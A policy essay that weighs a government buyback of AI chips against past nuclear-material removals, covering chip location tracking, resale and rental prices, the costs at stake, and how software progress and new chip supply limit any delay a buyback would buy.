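Location verification suits export control better than a buyback. CSET puts its accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not always, because parts of Malaysia are within 20 miles of Singapore. The method cannot tell two neighbouring data centers apart or show who is using the chip. A buyer who pays per chip would still have to send someone to read the serial numbers. A chip that does not reply may be smuggled, broken or disconnected from the internet.

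Nvidia already has a similar tool, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers confirm the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. It covers more than 100,000 data center chips, or about 0.5% of the world's 20 million. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds, companies whose business is renting out AI chips, to use the tool outside the United States. It gave no start date and did not say which chip models the rule would cover. Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for advanced chips.

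### What can be added to chips already sold?

Fleet Intelligence relies on signed reports from the chip. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia supports these only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. This excludes older chips, including the H100 and the 200,000 chips of its generation at Colossus 1.

Manufacturers could try to add location checks to older chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. The draft treaty proposes bundling this update with security patches or performance improvements that owners want. But owners can decline the update, and those with something to hide would decline it. MIRI also doubts that current chips are secure enough to withstand a determined government. It therefore treats firmware tracking as a supplement, somewhat useful for clusters of 16 to 100 chips and unnecessary for large ones, which investigators can find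 by other means.

Inspectors can monitor chips of any age or manufacturer by fitting cameras and tamper-evident seals to the data center that houses them, much as they do at a nuclear site. They have to find the building first, so this doesn't help with missing chips. A buyback has the same problem, because nearly all the chips that are easy to count are in large, working data centers, while the chips whose whereabouts worry governments most are the hardest to add any check to.

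### What could the untracked chips do?

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI together. Its authors estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by one of the plan's contributors. The method is to combine the visibility of large data centers with the customer records of Nvidia and its manufacturers. Applied to the whole installed base, the estimate leaves a remainder of

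20,000,000 × 0.015 = 300,000 chips

The 300,000 chips are more than half the number at Colossus 2. If all of them were H100s in one data center, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, they could repeat GPT-4's training in about two days.

The 98.5% figure also looks optimistic for anything short of full cooperation. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's computing power, twice the 1.5% remainder in the plan. Reaching 98.5% would therefore require investigators to recover at least half of the smuggled computing power. That is plausible if China is searching its own territory, but much less so if one country runs the buyback alone.

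Scattered chips are far less useful for training than the same number in one place. During training, each group of chips processes a different part of the data, and all the groups must regularly combine their results into one updated model. For a model with a trillion parameters (its adjustable numbers), each update is about a terabyte, even at one byte per parameter. The links inside a data center are built to carry that much data. An ordinary gigabit internet connection would need more than two hours per exchange, or two and a half years for 10,000 exchanges.

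Developers can reduce this burden by letting each site train its own copy of the model for a while and then share a compressed summary. The largest successful run of this kind so far reached about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, and it used AI chips at separate sites. Ordinary devices are a weaker substitute, and Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers.

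A government could instead gather the missing chips, but 300,000 H100s draw 210 megawatts, which would make them visible again. It would be more worrying if a state spread them over 300 buildings with 1,000 chips each. Each building would draw about 700 kilowatts, which satellites might well miss, and could alone pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about a month. Training a model on the scale of GPT-4 would take one building around 19 months. Whether the missing chips are dangerous therefore depends on how much computing a dangerous model needs, and better training methods keep lowering that amount.

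Scattering the chips also does little to stop people from running existing models, since separate copies do not need to exchange updates. If one copy of a large model needs 16 chips, 300,000 chips could run almost 19,000 copies. Someone who could not train a leading model on a hidden stock of chips might still use them to run many copies of a stolen or published one.

Even so, a chip buyer can tolerate a larger gap than a nuclear inspector. If 1.5% of the 7,350 kg that NNSA has removed or accounted for had gone missing, the loss would have been about 110 kg. As highly enriched metal, it would amount to roughly four significant quantities and occupy about six litres, and its holder would not need a power station to make it dangerous.

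## What would the chips cost, and how does their price change?

A buyer who has found the chips must still agree on a price with their owners. How long something lasts does not determine what people will pay for it. Uranium-235 barely decays, while newer models outclass a chip within a few years. Yet some very durable nuclear material has a price below zero, and some old AI chips became more expensive to rent in 2026.

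### Two purchases of weapons uranium

In 1994 the United States bought about 581 kg of highly enriched uranium (HEU) from Kazakhstan in an operation called Project Sapphire. The uranium was left over from a Soviet program to make submarine fuel, and the new Kazakh government did not want to guard it. Kazakhstan received roughly $25 million in cash and goods, or about $43,000 per kilogram, though some accounts put the total a little higher. The two governments negotiated the payment as part of a wider relationship, so it is only a loose guide to what the uranium was worth.

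The other purchase was about 860 times larger. Under an agreement signed in 1993, Russia took 500 tonnes of HEU from dismantled warheads, enough for some 20,000 weapons, and downblended it at its own plants. Each kilogram became about 29 kg of reactor fuel material. Shipments continued until December 2013, and the fuel produced about a tenth of American electricity over those two decades.

Power companies paid for most of this. The United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), a government company that became private in 1998, bought the fuel from Russia's state exporter and resold it to the owners of nuclear power plants. They needed low-enriched uranium anyway and would otherwise have bought it from an enrichment plant. The value of the fuel had two parts:

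fuel value = natural uranium needed × uranium price + enrichment work needed × enrichment price

USEC paid Russia for the enrichment work and recovered the money from its customers. The natural uranium was a bigger problem because customers usually supplied their own, which left Russia with an equivalent amount to sell. The US government spent $325 million on the uranium from the 1997 and 1998 deliveries, and in 1999 three Western companies agreed to buy much of the rest.

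Russia earned about $17 billion, compared with an original estimate of $12 billion. That total works out to $34,000 per kilogram, close to the price of one new H100. Taxpayers covered only a small part of the bill because downblending made the uranium unusable in weapons but preserved its commercial use. Its commercial value depended on the markets for uranium and enrichment, and in 2002 the two sides tied their price to those markets.

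### Nuclear material that costs money to give up

Spent fuel is a less favourable case than fresh HEU because it is intensely radioactive, so its owner has to shield it, guard it and eventually find somewhere to bury it. Under a policy adopted in 1996, the United States charges high-income countries a fee to take back spent research-reactor fuel of American origin. It offers poorer countries better terms. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification*, its budget request to Congress, describes giving these countries replacement LEU or "other incentives" to give up their material.

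Some material has no established disposal route. For Norway's remaining HEU, the department developed a mobile system that melts and dilutes the uranium on site, and plans to ship the system there in fiscal year 2027.

Surplus plutonium is an even clearer example. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so it outlasts any chip. The United States pledged to dispose of 34 tonnes of it and began building a factory to turn it into power-plant fuel. Costs rose sharply, and the government abandoned the factory in 2018 (Nikitin, 2024, *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*). It then chose to mix the plutonium with an inert material and bury it. The current administration has halted most of that work too, and is studying whether industry could use the plutonium as fuel after all.

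Holders of spent fuel or plutonium may therefore give it away, or even pay someone to take it. Owners of working chips have no such reason to sell cheaply.

### How long do chips keep working?

Chips last longer than people tend to think. Google's cloud service shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch, and Microsoft's retired the V100 after eight years. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that neither company retired its chips because they had stopped working.

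The best-known evidence that chips have short lives comes from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, faulty chips and chip memory caused 220 interruptions, or about nine a year for every hundred chips. Zeoli points out that this figure counts interruptions, and that a restart fixes most memory errors. Replacements are much rarer. At Delta, an American research cluster, staff replaced 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s per year. Those rates are imprecise because they are based on only six replaced cards, two of them H100s. But if 0.82% is about right, 95% of H100s would still work after six years.

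Owners switch chips off when a newer chip would make better use of the same electricity and floor space, so a buyer cannot count on wear to retire the old ones.

### What happened to prices and rents

Resale prices have fallen much faster than chips fail. Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026) reports that A100s which cost $10,000 to $15,000 new in 2023 were reselling for $2,800 to $4,500 in April 2026. The midpoints of those ranges give a fall of about 34% a year, and the extremes give 23% to 43%. The company trades in used hardware, and its figures are hard to check. Laurent (2026), in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026*, warns that published used prices are mostly asking prices, and finds A100s offered for $2,000 to $7,800.

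The H100 has kept its value better so far. Spheron, which rents out computing power, found new cards listed at $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026, a range that includes the 2025 price of about $31,000.

H100 rental prices have moved in both directions. Renting one cost up to $8 an hour during the 2023 shortage. By 2024 the price had dropped to about $2, and Latent Space, an AI newsletter, advised readers that year not to buy one. Contract prices tracked by the research firm SemiAnalysis fell more gradually, from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.83 in February 2026, according to IntuitionLabs.

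Rental prices for older chips then recovered. On one index, renting an H100 cost about $3.11 an hour in November 2026, up nearly 60% in a year, according to the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026). CoreWeave, a large company that rents out Nvidia chips, said prices for its A100 and H100 generations rose by 30 to 50% in a single quarter. It has also rented out A100s, a 2020 design, into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

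One reason is that H100s can still be the cheapest choice for some training, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, although it says very large models run best on the newest systems. 星島日報 cites the suggestion that the rise also came from lenders becoming stricter about loans for buying chips, which pushed would-be buyers into renting. The $3.11 price is still lower than when the index began in September 2024. Comparing it with SemiAnalysis's late-2023 figure implies a fall of about 22% a year, although the two indexes measure somewhat different contracts.

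Rents for the newest chips, by contrast, fell at the end of November. Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips dropped by 30 to 40% within weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a Chinese news agency's summary of reporting by The Information. The article attributes the drop to a new American export order, which left more chips on the domestic market, higher borrowing costs, and delays in building data centers. Elon Musk said that rents for large training clusters were still rising. It is too early to tell whether H100 rents will also fall, but a government that had fixed its buyback price in October would already need to reconsider it.

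### Who gains if chips keep their value?

Companies spread the cost of a chip over its expected life, so assuming a longer life makes each year's profit look better. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had all raised their estimates from three or four years to six by 2023, according to Introl's *Secondary GPU Markets*. Companies' estimates have since diverged; Hashrate Index notes that Amazon shortened the life it assumes for servers in the same quarter of 2025 that Meta lengthened its own.

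The investor Michael Burry argues that long accounting lives will hide $176 billion of costs between 2026 and 2028. He too has a financial interest, since his fund disclosed a bet against Nvidia's shares in 2025.

A chip's accounting life affects how selling it in a buyback looks to shareholders. If a company writes off a $31,000 chip evenly over six years, its books still value the chip at $15,500 after three. If the market price has fallen by 30% a year, the chip would sell for about $10,600. A company that accepted that price would have to report a loss of about $4,900 per chip, so its managers might prefer to keep running the hardware.

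Lenders have been more cautious than accountants. They usually want their money back within three to five years, according to *AI chip financing*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) reports that lenders lend 70 to 80% of the hardware's value and want yearly income of at least 1.3 times the debt payments. Most also insist on a five-year rental contract guaranteed by a big cloud company. They rely much more on the customer's promise to pay than on the value of a used chip.

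Nvidia guarantees, in a $500 billion leasing arrangement with Wall Street firms, that the leased chips will keep at least 25% of their original value throughout the lease. A chip that lost 30% of its value each year would fall below that level after just under four years. To stay above it for five years, a chip could lose no more than 24% a year.

A guarantee that could cost Nvidia a lot of money is better evidence of its confidence than a press statement. But Nvidia sells more chips if lenders believe the chips will last, and CoreWeave, which publicly defends the value of its chips, borrows against them. The SemiAnalysis analysts who track the rental market also sell price data and advice to lenders. Rents for older chips did rise, but most of the people who interpret the rise as a lasting change would profit if others believed them.

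### The lowest price an owner would accept

An owner who expects to earn money from a chip will compare the government's offer with those earnings. The lowest acceptable price, which economists call the reservation price, is:

minimum price = sum over each remaining year t of (rental income − running costs) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ + resale value ÷ (1 + r)ᵀ

Here r is the yearly discount rate, which reflects that income is worth less the later it arrives, and T is the year the owner would otherwise resell the chip. A company that uses its chips itself can replace the rental income in the formula with what it would pay to rent the same capacity.

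Suppose an owner rents out an H100 for 80% of the hours in a year at $3.11 an hour, which brings in about $21,800. Assume electricity, space and staff cost $7,000 a year, the discount rate is 10%, and the chip will resell for $3,000 when the owner is finished with it. The owner plans to rent the chip out for at most three more years and will stop earlier if running costs exceed the rent.

| What the owner expects | Net income in years 1, 2 and 3 | Minimum price |
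|---|---|---|
| Rents stay at $3.11 | $14,800, $14,800, $14,800 | $39,000 |
| Rents fall 30% a year after the first year | $14,800, $8,300, $3,700 | $25,300 |
| Rents drop 40% at once, then 30% a year | $6,100, $2,200, nothing | $9,800 |

Identical chips can therefore have very different minimum prices, depending on what their owners believe about the market. Running costs stay the same when rents fall, so an immediate 40% drop in rents lowers the minimum price by 61%. The rent also pays for the server and network around the chip, so a buyer who took only the chip would still have to compensate the owner for equipment left without a use.

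If every owner is offered the same price, those who expect rents to fall fastest sell first. An owner who expects rents to fall by 30% a year would accept $26,000, while one who expects stable rents would refuse. Owners with expensive electricity or idle chips would also sell early, much as Iran dismantled idle centrifuges early on.

Keeping the offer open makes this worse. If the government promises to buy chips for $26,000 at any time over the next year, even the pessimist should wait. Renting out the chip for the year and then selling it brings in $14,800 in rent and $26,000 from the sale. Together these are worth about $37,100 today, far more than the $26,000 from selling now. The government would be insuring every owner against falling prices for free, and the chips would keep running in the meantime.

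A price that falls on a published schedule avoids this. If the offer drops to $13,000 after a year, waiting is worth only about $25,300 today, so the pessimist sells at once. The schedule works only if owners believe the government will keep to it. If the government later raised its offer because it had received too few chips, owners would learn to wait for a higher price.

The unit of payment also matters, because paying per H100-equivalent can overpay for older chips. An A100 counts as about 0.3 H100-equivalents, so an offer of $31,000 per H100-equivalent would pay about $9,300 for it. That is at least twice what Standard Mobile Company says such a chip sells for, so dealers would buy A100s to hand them in.

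### The bill for a million H100s

At $31,000 each, a million H100s would cost $31 billion. If the price then fell by 30% a year for three years, the same chips would cost

$31,000 × 0.7³ × 1,000,000 ≈ $10.6 billion

If the price stayed the same, as it roughly did between 2025 and mid-2026, the government would save nothing by waiting. It would be betting on the price of computing power, and after the swings of 2026 it would be hard to say whether it is safer to assume that the price will fall or stay the same.

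Waiting for prices to fall also leaves the chips in use. At the sustained rate assumed earlier for an H100, a million H100s could perform about 3.8 × 10²⁸ operations in three years, enough to repeat GPT-4's training almost 1,900 times. A lower price doesn't by itself show that a chip is less dangerous.

Both totals are probably too low. A million chips is about 5% of the world's stock by number, and buying that many would push up the price of the chips still for sale. The totals also leave out the costs of transport, inspection and any compensation the law requires above the market price.

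The nuclear programs have never had budgets on this scale. The office that converts reactors, removes material and disposes of surplus plutonium received $328.0 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The larger chip bill, $31 billion, equals about 95 years of that budget, and the smaller one about 32 years. Even at the office's 2024 budget of $496.0 million, the larger bill would take more than 60 years to pay.

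| US nuclear budget, 2026 fiscal year | Amount | H100s it would buy at $31,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Removing material | $37.7 million | 1,200 |
| Converting reactors and supplying uranium | $143.2 million | 4,600 |
| Managing surplus plutonium | $147.0 million | 4,700 |
| Whole office | $328.0 million | 10,600 |

The office's entire budget would buy about 2% as many chips as Colossus 2 has. For 2027, the department asked Congress for less money for the office overall ($265.8 million) but more for removal work ($68.9 million).

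These budgets are small partly because the United States rarely pays a market price for the material. It spends the money on casks, ships, specialists and permits. The department requested $61.0 million for removals in 2026, when it planned to remove or confirm the disposition of only 20 kg. Much of the requested increase was for a large exercise with the mobile laboratories that package nuclear material abroad. In a chip buyback, by contrast, almost all the money would go to the sellers.

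The AI industry could afford $31 billion much more easily than a nonproliferation office could. Nishball and colleagues expect spending on AI hardware and data centers to exceed $2 trillion in 2028 alone, and $31 billion is about 1.5% of that. But a million H100s are a small share of the world's computing power. At $31,000 per H100-equivalent, the entire stock at the end of 2025 would have cost about $660 billion. That overstates the market price, since newer chips cost less per unit of computing power, but the stock has also grown considerably since then.

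### Could the buyer recover any of the cost?

USEC could resell Russia's uranium because power companies wanted the diluted product, but a shredded chip is just scrap. The gold, copper and other metals in an H100 are probably worth no more than a few tens of dollars. Even at a generous $50 per chip, a million chips would return $50 million, less than 0.2% of the $31 billion. The chip's fast memory is expensive when new, but the manufacturer bonds it into the same package as the processor, so recyclers cannot easily reuse it.

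The buyer would recover more money from whole servers, because their ordinary memory, storage drives and power supplies still work without the AI chips and could be resold. Memory is the most promising part, since SemiAnalysis reported in 2026 that its price had risen sixfold in a year. The resale income would still be modest, because the AI chips account for most of a server's value.

The government would have to keep the chips running to recover a large part of the cost. If it rented out a million H100s for approved work on the terms in the example, it would earn about $14.8 billion in the first year after running costs, nearly half of what it had paid. If rents then fell by 30% a year, it would earn almost $27 billion over three years. But it would have to supervise a million working chips, and it would lose income whenever it turned customers away. Chips in storage would earn nothing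 and, at a 30% annual decline, would lose $9.3 billion in value in the first year.

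## Would buying chips reduce the danger for long?

Each kilogram of highly enriched uranium removed from a research site reduces the danger for a long time, because it would have stayed usable in a weapon for longer than any government plans ahead and usually nobody replaces it. But buying a chip removes only the computing it would have done before its owner retired it. Factories also ship more computing power every quarter, and sellers can spend the buyer's money on it.

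### Old chips get cheaper but not weaker

The amount of uranium needed for a bomb hardly changes. Below a certain mass, U-235 cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, and clever design can lower that mass only so far. The IAEA has used the same significant quantity for HEU for decades. Some critics think the real amount is several times lower, but they don't expect it to fall every year.

The computing power needed for a given AI task does shrink. An H100 that still works performs as many operations per second in its fifth year as in its first, whatever has happened to its price. Meanwhile, developers find better training methods and better data, and most of these improvements also work on old chips. If they make each operation g times as productive every year, then

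useful work per chip after n years = original work × gⁿ

If efficiency triples every year, one chip can do the work of nine after two years and of 27 after three. If the price of an H100 also fell by 30% a year, a government that waited three years would pay about a third as much for each chip, but each could do 27 times as much.

### How fast software improves

Researchers usually measure software progress by how much less computing it takes each year to train a model to a fixed level of capability. Ho and colleagues (2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated a threefold reduction per year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a reduction of 16× to 60× per year for models from 2023 to 2025. It fits a line through the models that needed the least computing for their level of capability. It also counts post-training, the later stage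 in which developers refine a model, while the older study focused on the initial training.

Other estimates vary even more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates with error ranges that run from 1.1× to 300× a year. Its author's best guess is 10×, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. Developers rarely publish how much computing they used, so each estimate depends on few models. Some developers also train their models to do well on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, which makes progress look faster than it is.

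The table shows how several of these rates would affect a buyback. The last column assumes that the buyer takes half of all chips and nobody adds new ones.

| Software progress per year | Older chips whose work one chip can do after two years | Time until the remaining half can do what all the chips did |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4 | 12 months |
| 3× | 9 | 7.6 months |
| 10× | 100 | 3.6 months |
| 50× | 2,500 | 2.1 months |

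Software progress also makes the chips a buyer failed to find more dangerous. A hidden building with 1,000 H100s would need about 19 months to repeat GPT-4's training with the methods available when GPT-4 was trained. After two years of software progress, it would need about two months if training efficiency tripled each year, or about six days if it grew tenfold each year.

Owners of a few old chips may gain less than these rates suggest, because large training runs may benefit most from new methods. Epoch AI describes experiments in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had a 6.3-fold advantage over an older design in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and a 26-fold advantage at 3 × 10¹⁶.

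The other reason is that much of the progress probably comes from better data, including text written by stronger models. Developers can use a strong model to train a smaller one with much less computation, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the training computation. But somebody has to train the strong model first, so a buyback large enough to stop leading developers from training such models would slow this kind of progress for everyone. A small buyback would leave owners of old chips with plenty of strong models to copy from.

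### Why a 13-fold fall in price is not a 13-fold gain per chip

The price of using AI falls even faster than most estimates of software progress would suggest. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

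This decline comes from better hardware, better software and lower profit margins. Only the software gains make an installed chip more capable. Hardware gains require buying a new chip, and lower margins don't make a chip do more work.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of markups, hardware prices and algorithms. They combined archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how much text each model processed to complete a benchmark. For the most cost-effective models, the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They then looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition keeps markups low. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they found that the price still fell about 3-fold a year, which they attribute to algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data.

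Roodman and Bye give no such split, but a rough one is possible. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, new AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Dividing 13 by 1.49 leaves about 8.7 for software and margins together. Margins probably matter most when a capability is new. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a performance level falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, and suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium until competitors catch up. Dividing the slower rate by 1.49 gives 3.2, close to the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues. Some of that agreement may be luck, since shrinking margins probably still account for part of the slower rate.

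Other measures of price show very different trends. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) finds that prices adjusted for model quality roughly halved over a year, while the price per completed task stopped falling. Newer reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and the extra text cancelled out the lower price per word. Gundlach and colleagues find that running the leading models became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year. Both findings apply to customers who keep moving to more demanding models. Someone who only wants an existing capability can still benefit from its falling price.

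All these rates are sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. When Zhu left out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models barely changed, but the estimated price trend changed by 0.49 log points a year, or a factor of about 1.6. For a chip that is already installed, 3× a year is a defensible middle estimate of software gains, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

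### A shrinking share of the world's computing power

The opposing argument is that old chips matter less every year because new ones outnumber and outperform them. A million H100s made up about 4.7% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, those chips will make up 1.9% after one year and 0.75% after two. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that Nvidia already earned most of its AI revenue from the newer B300, and that the H100's share had dropped below 10%.

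Even these figures may overstate the value of old chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. New chips also have faster memory and better connections, which matter a lot for this work but aren't counted in H100-equivalents. An old chip's share of agentic capacity would therefore fall to about 22% of its former level in a year, compared with 38% for its share of raw capacity.

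Both arguments are correct, but they apply to different dangers. If a government fears that a rival will get ahead, the danger depends on the rival's share of computing power, and a stock of old H100s soon stops mattering. If it fears a particular capability, such as help with making a biological weapon, the danger depends on how much computing is needed to produce that capability. Epoch AI points out that rapid software progress could let novices train a model with that capability soon after the leading companies build one. Newer chips elsewhere would not take that ability away, although defenders could use them to look for threats and develop countermeasures.

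A buyer concerned with relative power should therefore buy the newest chips, which are also the most expensive and the least likely to be for sale. A buyer worried about a fixed capability has reason to buy old chips too, but would have to keep buying, because reaching that capability takes fewer and fewer of them over time.

### How much delay does a one-time purchase buy?

Suppose the world's computing capacity doubles every T months and a buyer removes a share b of it. The remaining share is 1 − b, and it grows back to the original total after d months, when

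(1 − b) × 2^(d/T) = 1

Solving for d gives the delay:

d = T × log₂(1/(1 − b))

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to make up the loss. If the buyer takes half of all chips, one doubling restores the total, so the delay is one doubling time, T. If the buyer takes 10% and capacity doubles every 12 months, the delay is 12 × 0.152, or about 1.8 months.

Capacity is currently growing faster than that. Epoch AI estimates 2.5-fold yearly growth, which makes T about nine months. This estimate is for quarterly sales, but the installed base eventually grows at the same rate if sales keep growing steadily and owners retire few chips. The two rates are already close. The installed base tripled in 2025, a doubling time of 7.6 months, and the more recent 2.6-fold growth in capacity corresponds to 8.7 months.

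If the world's AI chip capacity doubles every nine months, buying half of the chips gains nine months and buying 10% gains about six weeks. Buying a million H100s for $31 billion at the end of 2025 would have gained about 19 days. If capacity grew another 2.5-fold during 2026, the same purchase at the end of that year would gain about a week.

The formula can also run backwards. To gain a full year, the buyer would have to remove

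b = 1 − 2^(−12/9) ≈ 60%

of all computing capacity. At the end of 2025, that was almost 13 million H100-equivalents, which would cost about $400 billion at $31,000 each.

Even these delays are probably too long, because the formula assumes that a smaller stock keeps growing by the same percentage. Chip factories do not slow down because someone has shredded chips elsewhere. If they deliver as many new chips as they would have without the buyback, the shortfall stays the same size while the total grows around it. After t months the world is behind its original path by only

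T × log₂(1/(1 − b × 2^(−t/T)))

| Share of capacity bought | Delay at purchase (T = 12 months) | Delay at purchase (T = 9 months) | Delay left after one year (T = 9) | Delay left after two years (T = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 months | 1.4 months | 0.5 months | 0.2 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 9 months | 2.9 months | 1.1 months |
| 90% | 40 months | 30 months | 5.7 months | 2.0 months |

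Even if a buyer took 90% of the world's chips, only two months of delay would be left after two years. The remaining delay might be somewhat longer, because companies pay for new chips partly with income from old ones, and some would order fewer after losing that income. But the delay would end completely once the owners would have retired the purchased chips anyway.

Software progress shortens the delay further. If each year the number of operations grows 2.5-fold and software makes each operation three times as productive, what the world's chips can do grows 7.5-fold a year and doubles about every four months. Halving the number of chips would then gain a delay of about four months.

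Growth could also slow, which would make a purchase last longer. Epoch AI says growth was about 6-fold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and there are signs that it has slowed again since 2024. The apparent later slowdown is not statistically significant, and it may only be a pause before Nvidia's new Rubin chips appear in the sales figures. If the doubling time stretched to 18 months, any delay, measured at the time of purchase, would be twice as long as with a nine-month doubling time. However, very large data centers take about two years to build, so companies are already building much of the capacity they will add in the next two years. Meta's planned Hyperion site alone should have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

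### Sellers can spend the money on new chips

The calculations so far assume that a buyback does not increase orders for new chips. But an owner who sells working hardware still has customers, staff and a building full of power and cooling equipment, so the obvious use for the money is to buy replacements.

How much computing power the owner can replace depends on what the buyer pays. The performance a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.49 each year, so an owner who bought chips two years ago can now replace their computing power for about 45% of the original price. If the buyer pays more than that, the owner can buy more computing power than they sold. H100s still sell for close to their 2025 price, so a buyer who paid the market rate would be funding an upgrade.

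Limited electricity also gives owners a reason to replace old chips. Many data centers cannot easily get more power, and newer chips make better use of the power they have. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that computing power per watt improved 1.34-fold a year. At that rate it improves 2.4-fold in three years, so an owner who replaces three-year-old hardware could get more than twice the computing power from the same grid connection.

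In 2009 the US "cash for clunkers" program paid drivers who scrapped an old car and bought a more efficient new one. Dealers destroyed nearly 680,000 old cars and sold as many new ones. Congress intended this, because it wanted to help carmakers as well as reduce fuel use. But a government that bought old chips to reduce computing power would be paying to increase it if sellers replaced them with more powerful ones.

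A shortage of chips limits this effect for a while. If manufacturers have already sold everything they can make, sellers can use the buyback money to get new chips only by outbidding other customers. Prices rise and the new chips go to different companies, but the total does not grow any faster. In the longer run, higher prices encourage manufacturers to expand, and the buyback would have helped pay for the expansion.

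The buyer could require sellers not to order new chips for several years. This would work for a company that wanted to leave the business, but the chips it did not order would go to someone else. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship the equivalent of about 23 million H100s in 2026, enough to replace a million H100s every 16 days. Nvidia alone appears to be adding more computing power this year than the world had at the end of 2025, though the comparison is rough because the shipment and installed-base figures use slightly different conversions.

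### Why removed uranium did not come back

The nuclear programs avoided this problem because governments also restricted new supply. Since 1992, American law has allowed exports of HEU for a research reactor only if the reactor cannot yet use LEU. The recipient must also promise to switch when a suitable LEU fuel exists, and the United States must be developing that fuel. A 2012 law scheduled a ban on HEU exports to makers of medical isotopes. The ban took effect in January 2022, after the government certified that hospitals could get enough of the main isotope without HEU.

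Production had largely stopped too. The United States ended its HEU production in 1992, and both it and Russia had far more left from the Cold War than their reactors could use. Hardly anyone was therefore replacing the material that removal teams took away. In the delay formula, a stock that does not grow has an infinite doubling time, so any removal is permanent.

Demand for HEU shrank along with supply. Most new research reactors used LEU, and operators converted or closed many of the old ones, so few institutes that gave up their HEU had a reason to ask for more.

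The restrictions had gaps. In 2004 Germany opened a research reactor near Munich that ran on HEU, buying the fuel from Russia after the United States objected to the design. Iran could replace any uranium it gave up by running its own centrifuges. But these were exceptions in a shrinking market, while AI chips are one of the fastest-growing products in the world.

### What would a limit on new chips have to cover?

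A one-year halt to sales of new AI chips would delay capacity growth by a year, as much as buying 60% of all existing chips. The government would not have to find or buy any installed chips, although manufacturers would lose an enormous amount of income. A buyback of any affordable size would gain only days or weeks unless new sales were also limited in some way. Under such a limit, new chips would not replace the ones removed, much as the highly enriched uranium (HEU) that was removed was not replaced.

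The limit would not have to stop production entirely. If it stretched the doubling time from nine months to three years, buying half of all chips would gain three years by the basic formula. But software would still improve. If it kept improving 3-fold a year, holding the total capability of the world's chips steady would mean removing two thirds of them every year, even if no new ones were added. A buyer could not keep that up for long, so even a strict limit would only delay a given capability. The delay could be longer than calculated if researchers short of chips ran fewer experiments and found improvements more slowly.

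A limit would be easiest to impose on Nvidia and the few other companies that design most of the world's AI chips, almost all of which depend on the same manufacturer in Taiwan. The main gap would be China, which has its own industry. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, but they are much weaker than Nvidia's and equal only about 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, or at most 6% using the estimates most favourable to Huawei.

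If every other company stopped making AI chips and Huawei continued at its 2026 rate, Huawei would add only about 4% a year to the world capacity that existed at the end of 2025. The same output would matter much more to a buyback inside China. Chinese firms held about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. If a buyer had removed half of them, one year of Huawei's production would have made up the loss.

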